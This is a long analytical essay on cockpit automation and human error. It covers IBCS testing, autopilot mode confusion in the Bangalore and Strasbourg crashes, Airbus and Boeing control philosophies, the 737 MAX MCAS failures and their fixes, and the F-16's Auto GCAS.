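The Army is now replacing Patriot's separate control arrangements with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes a network that connects command centres to several kinds of radar and to Patriot launchers, so a crew no longer has to depend on the radar beside it. In 2003 such a network might have shown the Patriot crew that the Tornado was one of a friendly pair, if the connection had worked. The crew's communications equipment had not arrived, and a new system can have the same problem.

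IBCS gave its designers a chance to plan the command centre, the displays and the division of authority together, but it is only partly a new design because the Army uses interface kits to connect older Patriot radars and launchers. Developers now update the software in short cycles, and the Army submits a new test plan each year, which should make it easier to go back and correct mistakes. In 2017, however, Hawley said that he saw the same one-way process in the development of such successors.

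The published interception results are encouraging. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, says in ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) that all 32 flight tests since 2015 were successful. According to the U.S. Army, soldiers used IBCS on 2 October 2025 to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles with one interceptor each. This was the last part of a follow-on operational test, which was also meant to check whether the Army had corrected faults found in the first. DOT&E's March 2023 report on the first test is classified.

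A new radar for the network is less mature. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls it "not currently suitable" because prototypes were unreliable and took too long to set up and move. The tests also did not show how well the radar would work against tactical ballistic missiles, because the computer models were not valid for that purpose.

Successful interceptions are weak evidence that IBCS would prevent failures like those of 2003. Even if IBCS failed one flight test in 11 on average, it would have about a one in 20 chance of passing 32 in a row. More importantly, a crew that fires at everything would do well in a test that counts only destroyed targets. To find out whether IBCS has solved Patriot's problem, testers would need to send friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment towards the battery, mix them with real threats, cut some of the network connections, and count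 how often the crew correctly held its fire.

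## Mode confusion in airliners and the fixes that followed

When the Patriot director ordered launchers to ready in 2003, the batteries were in a mode in which the order caused a launch. Psychologists call this error mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do. Airliners provide better evidence about it than missile batteries do, because investigators publish their crash reports and researchers can use simulators to test what ordinary airline pilots know.

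### How an autopilot changes modes

A mode determines what the autopilot holds constant. In vertical speed mode on a Boeing 737-300, the pilot chooses a rate of climb and the autopilot maintains it. In level change mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to maintain an airspeed, and the aircraft climbs at whatever rate results. Pilots select these modes on a panel below the windscreen. For longer stretches, they type a route, with altitudes and speeds, into the flight management system, which can fly the aircraft from shortly after take-off to landing. Short text codes on the main flight display show which modes are active.

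Some mode changes follow a pilot's command, but others happen automatically. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, for example, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It may also change modes to protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects a climb so steep that the 737 loses too much speed, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, and the rate of climb can change dramatically without anyone touching the controls.

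The same action can also have different effects at different moments. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its autopilot entered "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and maintains speed by descending. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes at least three ways into this mode. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot apparently did this without realising he was that close to the earlier altitude, so he had no reason to expect a mode change and little reason to check for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

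### What pilots knew about their own autopilots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with stories to tell may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high. The stories still helped the researchers choose which situations to test.

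Sarter and Woods then asked 20 pilots to fly for an hour in a 737-300 training simulator, on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the aircraft, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Most managed the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about what the automation would do in less usual situations:

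| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 of 20 said at once that they would disconnect it |
| Predict the mode codes during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the main ones |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

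Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulled them back and let go during an emergency stop, the engines would speed up again. Some pilots could explain this when asked afterwards but had not thought of it when they needed it. The pilots only described what they would do, and two said they would hold the levers back "just in case", so a real emergency might have gone better than the table suggests.

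The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related symbols disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. People are poor at noticing that something has gone missing, so removing symbols was a bad way to signal a fault.

### Looking at a mode without understanding it

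In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to find out whether pilots were failing to look at the codes or failing to understand them. Twenty experienced pilots each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour. Three times during each flight, the experimenters made the display show the wrong mode for that phase of flight for several minutes. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report that pilots looked at the false code on 31 of the 60 occasions, and that a pilot said it was wrong only once.

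That result is less damning than it appears, because a pilot whose aircraft is at the right height and speed may reasonably pay little attention to an odd code. Some pilots' inaction in another part of the study is harder to excuse. The experimenters arranged for the aircraft to cruise in a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it would not start its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode in time, but nine others looked at the code and did nothing. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

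Pilots often didn't look at genuine mode changes either. They did not look at the code within 20 seconds for 34% of the modes they had selected themselves, 31% of the automatic changes they had reason to expect, and 40% of the less expected ones. Björklund and colleagues found much the same in 2006 with six crews in a 737 simulator. The crews were supposed to check each new mode on the display and then call it out, but they made 146 callouts for 521 changes, and in 114 of those callouts the pilot spoke before looking.

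People who stress human limits can cite the missed changes as evidence, but the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT were attentive enough to read the code and still didn't act on it. The code named the mode, but the pilots had to work out what it implied. A message that the aircraft would stay at its present height past the planned descent point might have helped them, and would have given them the predictability that Johnson and colleagues ask for. But such a message requires software that compares the mode with the flight plan, which is a larger change than redrawing a symbol.

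### The crash near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people aboard approached Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The crew had planned to approach from one direction, but learned that this would mean a delay and agreed to another approach. They now had to set up a 3.3-degree descent.

The A320's autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen rate. Pilots switched between the two modes with a button, but they used the same knob to set the number in both and read it in the same small window. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". Letters beside the number identified the mode.

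The aircraft left 5,000 feet descending at 3,300 feet a minute. The crew apparently intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a ground speed of 150 knots is just under 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft was descending almost four times too fast. After about 30 seconds the captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent. Fifteen seconds later the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, killing 87 people. At the intended angle it would have lost only about 650 feet by then.

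The mix-up is probable but not proven. The investigators also considered whether the crew had set the wrong value in the right mode, and whether the equipment had failed. In September 1992, engineers found that a fault could corrupt a number on its way from the window to the autopilot's computer, though the investigators thought this very unlikely to have caused the crash. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that the same captain had met an unexplained descent of 5,000 feet a minute in another A320 less than seven weeks earlier. That time he noticed, overrode the autopilot and levelled off. He had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320.

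Other weaknesses kept anyone from catching the error. The two pilots had never flown together, communicated poorly and left out several required callouts. They concentrated on lining up with the runway, which the cockpit made easier than watching their height. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's position on a map, but no comparable display showed its path relative to the ground. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground.

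### What the new display could fix

Within a month, the French authorities had warned airlines about confusing the two modes and told them to check their manuals, working methods and crews' knowledge, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). The window later changed and now shows a rate of descent with two more digits, so 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300" and no longer resembles "-3.3".

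This is about as good as a display retrofit can be. The autopilot already had the correct information, but the old window abbreviated it misleadingly. Nobody had to rewrite the autopilot's logic or teach pilots a new task. A pilot who expects two digits and a decimal point but glances at four digits has a good chance of noticing, even if tired or in a hurry.

After the repair, one knob still controlled both modes, so a pilot could still select the wrong one. The extra digits would not have helped with the fault found in September 1992, in which the window displayed the pilot's number correctly while the autopilot followed a different one. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation also asked for the target to appear on the main flight display. If that figure came from the autopilot's computer, pilots could compare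 it with the one they had entered.

The commission also wanted a picture of the descent and the terrain, so that pilots could watch their height as easily as their position on the map. Such a picture is harder to add to an existing aircraft because it needs terrain data and screen space. But it might have revealed a dangerous descent whatever its cause, whereas the extra digits could prevent only this confusion.

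### Airbus and Boeing on who has the last word

The display window at Strasbourg affected what the pilots knew. Airbus and Boeing have also disagreed about pilots' authority, in particular whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits engineers set for an aircraft.

The A320, which entered service in 1988, passes the pilot's commands through computers that normally keep the aircraft within fixed limits. A pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further, and a pilot who pulls fully back cannot stall it. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, also has flight-control computers. Its controls resist as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it.

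The cockpits also differ in what pilots can feel. Boeing links the two control columns, so each pilot can feel the other's commands, and the automatic throttle moves the thrust levers when it changes the power. The A320's two sidesticks move independently, and its thrust levers stay still while the automatic system adjusts the engines. Sarter and Woods mention throttle movement among the cues that designers had reduced or removed from modern cockpits.

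The case for firm limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull back as hard as possible without worrying about a stall. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies the engineers didn't foresee, when overstressing the aircraft may be the only way to save it. This repeats the earlier dispute about anticipating real use, since a firm limit is only as good as the designers' idea of what pilots will need.

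Each side can cite individual crashes. Iced-up speed sensors disabled the stall protection on an Air France A330 before it fell into the Atlantic in 2009. One pilot held his sidestick back for most of the fall, and his colleagues could not feel it. But linked controls do not guarantee that pilots will work together. Mumaw and colleagues describe both pilots of a Flash Airlines Boeing 737 trying to control the aircraft as it dived into the sea in 2004.

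Accident totals are unlikely to settle the argument. Suppose two fleets each make 100 million flights, and one has 10 fatal accidents while the other has 15. If the fleets were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Most of those accidents would also have nothing to do with final authority. Airlines differ in their training, routes and maintenance, and Boeing's fleet includes many 737s whose controls work quite differently from the 777's. A manufacturer's general philosophy also does not describe every system it builds. The 737 MAX, for example, had an added function for pushing the nose down.

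Mode confusion affects both Airbus and Boeing aircraft. The A320 at Strasbourg stayed within its flight limits until it hit the mountain, so its computers did not intervene. In 2013 the crew of an Asiana 777 let their speed fall too low while landing at San Francisco because they didn't realise that the automatic throttle had stopped maintaining it. The pilots had linked controls and full authority to add power, but they saw the need too late.

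### Training, new displays and alarms

Airlines can change training much sooner than they can replace aircraft. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation on Boeing's work in this area, recommended better training in the short term and new cockpit interfaces in the longer term. The usual courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but left them to learn on the job why a mode existed and when to use it. The aircraft often gave them little information about its logic, so they could fly for years with a mistaken idea of how it worked.

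Mumaw also pointed out that a design improvement has to reach models already in production to make much difference to safety. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, so a new cockpit design helps only a small part of the world's fleet at first. But a gradual update can temporarily make things worse for pilots who move between old and new cockpits, even if it improves each cockpit it reaches. When Sarter and Woods conducted their survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots sent in 54 reports about problems entering data, most often because a format that worked in one aircraft didn't work in the next. Some of these problems contributed to aircraft missing their assigned altitudes.

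The most thorough official review came two decades after Strasbourg, when the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) gave the FAA 29 findings and 18 recommendations. AIN's *Working Group Outlines Recommendations for Human-automation Interaction* (2014) traces the 34-member group to the period after the 1995 crash at Cali, Colombia. The group found that pilots still commonly had trouble selecting and understanding autopilot modes. It recommended better training and procedures in the near term and, in the longer term, fewer and simpler modes with clearer feedback when they change. Boeing's programme had divided the work in much the same way 13 years earlier.

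The group's report, the FAA's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), also expressed concern about pilots' declining knowledge and skills and about the complexity of aircraft and operations. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of lessons that draws on the report, cautions against calling automation another crew member, because pilots may then expect the wrong things of it. Seven of the 20 pilots in the 737 study had made such an error. They entered a new target but forgot to turn on a mode that would pursue it, as if telling a colleague who would understand what they wanted.

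Researchers have also tried to make mode changes more noticeable. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) compared a redesigned flight display with a traditional one and found significant differences in where and how long 20 participants looked and how mentally demanding they found the task. Given the 747 study, though, looking at a display more effectively does not prove that participants understood it better. A designer would also want to know how many of them could say what the aircraft was about to do.

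The ground proximity alarm missing at Strasbourg has a stronger record, and it doesn't require pilots to understand modes. US airlines had to fit it after a crash in 1974. In the five years before 1975, large US airliners flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year. From 1979 to 1989, according to the FAA, there were only three such accidents, one in 1985 and two in 1989. The old rate would have produced about 30, so luck cannot explain the decline, though changes to air traffic procedures probably contributed.

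This alarm was a retrofit on many aircraft, and it worked because it added an independent check on the result. It could still sound if a pilot had chosen the wrong mode, entered the wrong number or stopped paying attention. Early versions gave so many false warnings in French trials in the 1970s that France did not make the system compulsory and Air Inter decided not to install it. By 1992 the technology had improved and Air Inter was buying equipment for its A320s, but had not begun fitting it. Waiting for a better version was defensible, but it left the aircraft near Strasbourg with no alarm at all. An alarm also does not always prevent a crash. Mumaw and Billman describe several crashes in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down despite ground warnings that in some cases lasted ten seconds.

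How often pilots confuse modes today is uncertain. The 2020 review listed wrong mode selections among the difficulties raised in discussions with pilots and airlines, but it found only two eye-tracking studies of whether airline pilots looked at mode changes as they happened. The researchers finished collecting data for the larger study by February 2000, so the best-known figures are more than 25 years old and cannot show whether later training and displays have helped.

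### Did the designers consult pilots?

The A320 is a fairly pure case of early design. Airbus developed its flight controls, autopilot, displays and rules of authority for a new aircraft and did not have to fit them around an old cockpit. Settling these things together at the start was still not enough to prevent a display window in which two very different commands looked nearly the same.

Pilots did take part in the process. The Commission of Investigation noted that the authorities had set special conditions for the new cockpit and put particular effort into evaluating it in real and simulated flights. One condition required the aircraft to indicate the active mode by something more than the position of a button. The A320 met it with the letters in the window. But a pilot changing plans at night may not notice an indication even when it is present and correct. Also, the pilots who evaluate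 a new aircraft are usually test pilots, who know it far better than a captain with 162 hours.

The commission concluded that such confusion could happen again, whatever the level of training. It asked for a study of how manufacturers could learn more about "the probable behaviour of the user" before adopting new cockpit ideas. It also asked for certification rules that would account for likely human error and recommend experiments to test for it. Both requests suggest that the original process had focused too much on whether the cockpit was usable and too little on how people would misuse it.

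Sarter and Woods found serious gaps in pilots' understanding with only 20 pilots and about 20 hours in a training simulator. A manufacturer could run a study of this size before delivering any aircraft, which is evidence against the idea that only years of service can reveal such problems. It is equally a reason not to rely on early design alone, because a design team can finish its work early without running such a test. However, the researchers had an advantage over a design team because they chose their awkward situations from the reports of pilots who already flew the aircraft.

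Designers can get part of that list from an earlier aircraft. In 1986 and 1987 the researcher Earl Wiener asked pilots of the Boeing 757 whether its automation still surprised them, and about 55% of those with more than a year's experience said it did. He published the results in 1989, too late to inform the design of the A320 but in time for later aircraft.

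## Automatic functions added to existing aircraft: MCAS and Auto GCAS

Engineers have added functions to older aircraft designs that can move the controls without a pilot's request. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was a main cause of two crashes that killed 346 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has saved pilots. The 737 dates from the 1960s and the F-16 from the 1970s, so both functions came decades after the basic design. Their late addition alone therefore cannot explain why MCAS did so much worse than Auto GCAS.

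### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that, in tight manoeuvres and close to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Airliners rarely fly in such conditions, but the rules cover them. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to pilots as its predecessor and chose to correct the difference with software.

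MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder. It operates only when a pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are up, and the angle of attack is high. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a small vane on each side of the nose measures it.

### How one bad sensor caused repeated dives

The original MCAS used only one of the two vanes. The MAX has two flight control computers that take turns. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, each had access to the other's data but could not use it. If the vane on the active side read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

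Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column that moves the stabiliser electrically. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the vane still read high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later. MCAS did not account for the stabiliser's existing position, so its movements could add up even though each command was limited. If each command moved the stabiliser two units and the pilot moved it back one unit before releasing the switch, it would be four units out of position after four rounds. Eventually the crew could not hold the nose up even by pulling on the column, which moves the elevator, a separate surface.

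Pilots could also counter MCAS with the general procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which they cut the power to its electric motor and turn a wheel by hand. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that crews would react quickly enough, but Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck* reports that this assumption was wrong. The same false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column strongly and loudly, and could corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. Crews had to work out the cause from several symptoms while the nose kept dropping.

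An alert that the two vanes disagreed could have helped the pilots. Boeing had intended it for every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

### What pilots knew, before and between the crashes

Indonesian investigators found that the flight manual and crew training had no information about MCAS, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had also rejected the idea of an indicator light for it. Pilots could still see the stabiliser wheel turning and the nose going down, but they had no reason to expect that releasing a switch would make MCAS start again.

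Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft was two months old, and mechanics had just fitted a replacement vane sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes the official report as treating Boeing as the catalyst while listing nine contributing factors. A better repair check might therefore also have prevented the crash, but an airliner should be able to survive a single badly calibrated part.

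Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the fault, and a day later, on 7 November, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised version of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. It also told Boeing to work on the software, but the aircraft kept flying, and for four months the written procedure was the only protection against a fault in the software's logic. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that this projection came from the FAA's own risk analysis, which nobody outside the agency and Boeing saw at the time.

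On 10 March 2019 the left stick shaker on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began immediately after take-off and did not stop. The nose then dropped four times without a command from the crew. They did not recover from the last dive, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation's conclusion that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. Airlines had received the revised procedure the previous November, so the investigators presumably thought it did not fit what this crew faced.

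### The repair

The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. Each of the main changes answers a particular fault:

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one vane | The software compares both vanes, and MCAS cannot use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Releasing the switch reset MCAS | MCAS acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
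| Repeated commands added up | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |
| The disagreement alert depended on an option | The alert works on every MAX |
| Crews did not know about MCAS | Pilots must complete training that covers it, and the manual has eight new or revised procedures |

The flight control computers now also check each other's stabiliser commands and shut down erroneous ones.

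These changes reflect a different assumption about people. The FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Most of the repair therefore reduces what pilots have to do and how fast they have to do it, which is close to what people who stress human limits recommend.

Aviation Week reports that the FAA told Boeing in an October letter, nearly two years after the MAX returned to service, that some safety assessments for the MAX 7, a later version, still relied on crew actions the company had not properly documented. US law now also requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' reaction times on tests or analysis.

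The main repair needed no new sensor, because the second vane was already on the aircraft and its data already reached both computers. Programmers had only to let MCAS use it. Before approving the changes, the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator testing, consistent with the earlier point that retesting can cost far more than programming. This time, airline crews joined Boeing's own pilots as evaluators. Boeing and the FAA chose the crews to represent a range of experience.

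Software that compares two vanes can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which vane is wrong. This hardly matters for MCAS, because pilots seldom need it and it can stop when the vanes disagree. Stopping a stall warning is riskier, because the stall might be real. After the 2020 repair, a bad vane could still shake one pilot's column for the rest of the flight.

### The dispute over modern crew alerting

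Modern airliners have alerting systems that sort messages into warnings, cautions and advisories and help the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737 does not meet the latest standard for these systems, and the FAA had repeatedly excused new versions of it. After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that barred new exceptions after December 2022. By then Boeing had certified the MAX 8 and MAX 9 but not the MAX 7 or MAX 10.

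Boeing asked for an exemption, and its chief executive hinted that the company might otherwise cancel both aircraft. The safety argument for the exemption was that pilots who move between MAX versions would be worse off with two different alerting systems. The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America, agreed. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, disagreed. It said modern alerting was needed to reduce "startle-effect and confusion" when several systems fail together, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Victims' families and Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, opposed the exemption, according to Claims Journal (2022).

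Some evidence supports the argument about common cockpits, such as the trouble 737-300 pilots had with slightly different versions of the same software. But nobody seems to have measured whether a mixed fleet would cause more confusion than the old alerts do. The argument also grows stronger with every aircraft Boeing delivers. By this reasoning, keeping a weak early design becomes safer the longer it stays in use, which is an example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

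Upgrading the alerting on every MAX would have addressed both sides' concerns. The Columbian's *Congress clears FAA to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 unchanged* reports that two technical experts sent the Senate a proposal for such an upgrade, which would probably have cost Boeing at least $1 billion, but it won no support. In December 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 on condition that every MAX receive two smaller improvements at Boeing's expense. Senator Maria Cantwell, who proposed the condition, called it much stronger than a plain exemption. The condition added less than that suggests, because Canadian and European regulators had already said they would require the same retrofits.

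One of the improvements is a switch that silences a false stick shaker. The other is an "enhanced angle-of-attack system", which identifies which vane is wrong. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane is working properly. For example, a healthy vane swings briefly to a high value at take-off, and a vane struck by a bird may jump to a very high value and lose its heating current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an alert that identifies the left or right vane.

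Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s, and say that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. If the engineers also used those failures to design the monitors, this was a fairly easy test. The search may be more significant than this result, because the older 737s had been flying for nearly two decades before the MAX entered service, and Boeing could probably have looked for vane failures in their records while designing MCAS.

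The upgrade also needs new software in an old computer that handles stall warnings. Boeing and the FAA had concluded that this computer should meet a stricter standard than before. Boeing asked for an exemption until October 2028 so it could use the computer while completing the paperwork. ALPA, which had supported Boeing over crew alerting, opposed the exemption, according to FlightGlobal.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the retrofit deadlines run from the second approval. From October 2027 every newly built MAX must have both improvements, and from October 2029 airlines may not fly an older one without them. The FAA had told operators to expect instructions for installing the hardware only after the MAX 10's approval, so most of the work on the existing fleet is still to come. If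 airlines take until the deadline, the last aircraft will get the improvements 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

### How Auto GCAS works

*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 that was working properly flew into the ground, killing 24 people. Some fighter pilots lose consciousness in hard turns. Others become disoriented, or focus so closely on a target that they forget the ground. The ground proximity alarm that worked so well in airliners is less useful in fighters, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to it and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way.

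Auto GCAS automatically flies the aircraft away from an imminent collision with the ground. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain ahead, built from elevation data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can end the recovery at any time.

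*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three requirements that Auto GCAS's designers followed, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions with the ground. The system's purpose comes last, and the order determines what to do when the requirements conflict. If recovering earlier would save a few more aircraft but interrupt pilots on ordinary low-level flights, the designers have to accept those losses. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident in the historical record.

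The pilot's override also creates a risk, because a disoriented pilot who is certain that the aircraft is climbing could cancel a recovery that would have saved it. The designers accepted this risk, perhaps because a system that pilots cannot stop would be much more dangerous if it activated in error.

### A budget for false activations

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it can't protect them if it annoys them enough to do so. False activations could easily have outnumbered real ones, because the 34 accidents average fewer than three a year across the whole fleet. If the fleet flew 200,000 sorties a year and the system took over wrongly on one in 1,000, pilots would experience 200 false activations a year, compared with two or three real emergencies.

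Earlier warning systems defined "too close" as a height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team used time instead. In a second and a half, an aircraft descending at 200 metres a second loses 300 metres, while one descending at 20 metres a second loses 30. A fixed 300-metre margin would trigger the system constantly in low-level flight, and a 30-metre margin would be far too small in a steep dive.

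To find out how long Auto GCAS should wait before taking over, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground. It was about 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a pilot would normally have acted, and the remaining time allows for errors in the terrain data and the prediction.

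This measurement almost certainly had to come from pilots, and the team needed it early because the time limit determines how accurate the prediction must be. If the team had built the prediction first and then discovered that it needed a four-second margin, they would have had to improve its accuracy or annoy the pilots. By 2010 the programme had carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in test flights, and the Air Force began using the system on F-16s in late 2014.

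### Whether pilots trust it

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. Lyons and colleagues appear to have written about the same group, so the two papers are not independent. The pilots' trust depended most on the absence of false activations. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned in training.

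Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most had trusted it too little at first and now trusted it only slightly less than they thought its abilities warranted. Asked to choose from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, the majority were comfortable with level 7, at which the computer acts and then reports. This is surprising in a profession that values self-reliance, but these pilots had watched the system work many times.

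The pilots disagreed about a display that warns of a coming recovery. Two arrowheads appear at the sides of the head-up display, move towards each other, and meet when the recovery begins. This makes the machine predictable in Johnson and colleagues' sense, and it gives pilots a chance to pull up first. But it also shows exactly how low they can fly before the system intervenes. Three of the 15 said that Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one pilot reported flying lower more comfortably. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

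Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it to about the right degree. Unexpectedly, activations did not damage its reputation. The researchers also found that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly on operations, which supports the test pilots' worry. All of this evidence is about opinions, however. Showing whether pilots really fly lower would require flight recordings from before and after the system arrived.

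### How many pilots it has saved

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, which appears to be the most recent published count. An earlier count from the Air Force Research Laboratory was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Both figures come from organisations that helped develop the system, and deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement, because a pilot who was merely distracted might have looked up in time.

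Even so, the numbers are plausible. AFRL's ten saves came in less than six years, or nearly two a year, and the fleet used to lose two or three F-16s a year in this way. There is little doubt about at least one case. A student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the head-up display's video shows the aircraft diving until the system rolled it upright and began to pull up. Before the system entered service, the Air Force projected that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. By the manufacturer's count, it has already saved more than 10 people.

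A list of saves leaves out any crashes Auto GCAS failed to prevent and any harm it did. An AFRL specialist said the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 versions that first received it, but a count of saves alone can't support that claim.

### What the comparison isolates

The two functions differed in how much authority they had and in how pilots could respond:

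| | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A high reading from one vane | A predicted path that meets the terrain |
| Effect of a pilot's counter-command | Interrupts it, but it can act again five seconds later | Ends the recovery |
| Limit on its effect | On each command, but not on the total | Returns control once the aircraft is clear |
| Sign that it is about to act | None | Converging arrowheads |
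| Can pilots switch it off? | Only by cutting power to the stabiliser motor | Yes |

The second row probably matters most. Pilots of both aircraft could override the automatic function immediately. On the F-16 this ended the intervention, but on the MAX the system would push the nose down again five seconds later.

People tend to conflate timing, participation and depth. Comparing MCAS with Auto GCAS holds timing roughly constant, because both were added to existing aircraft. Auto GCAS shows that late additions are not bound to work badly. Engineers can give an old aircraft a new function with a great deal of authority, and pilots may accept it and benefit from it.

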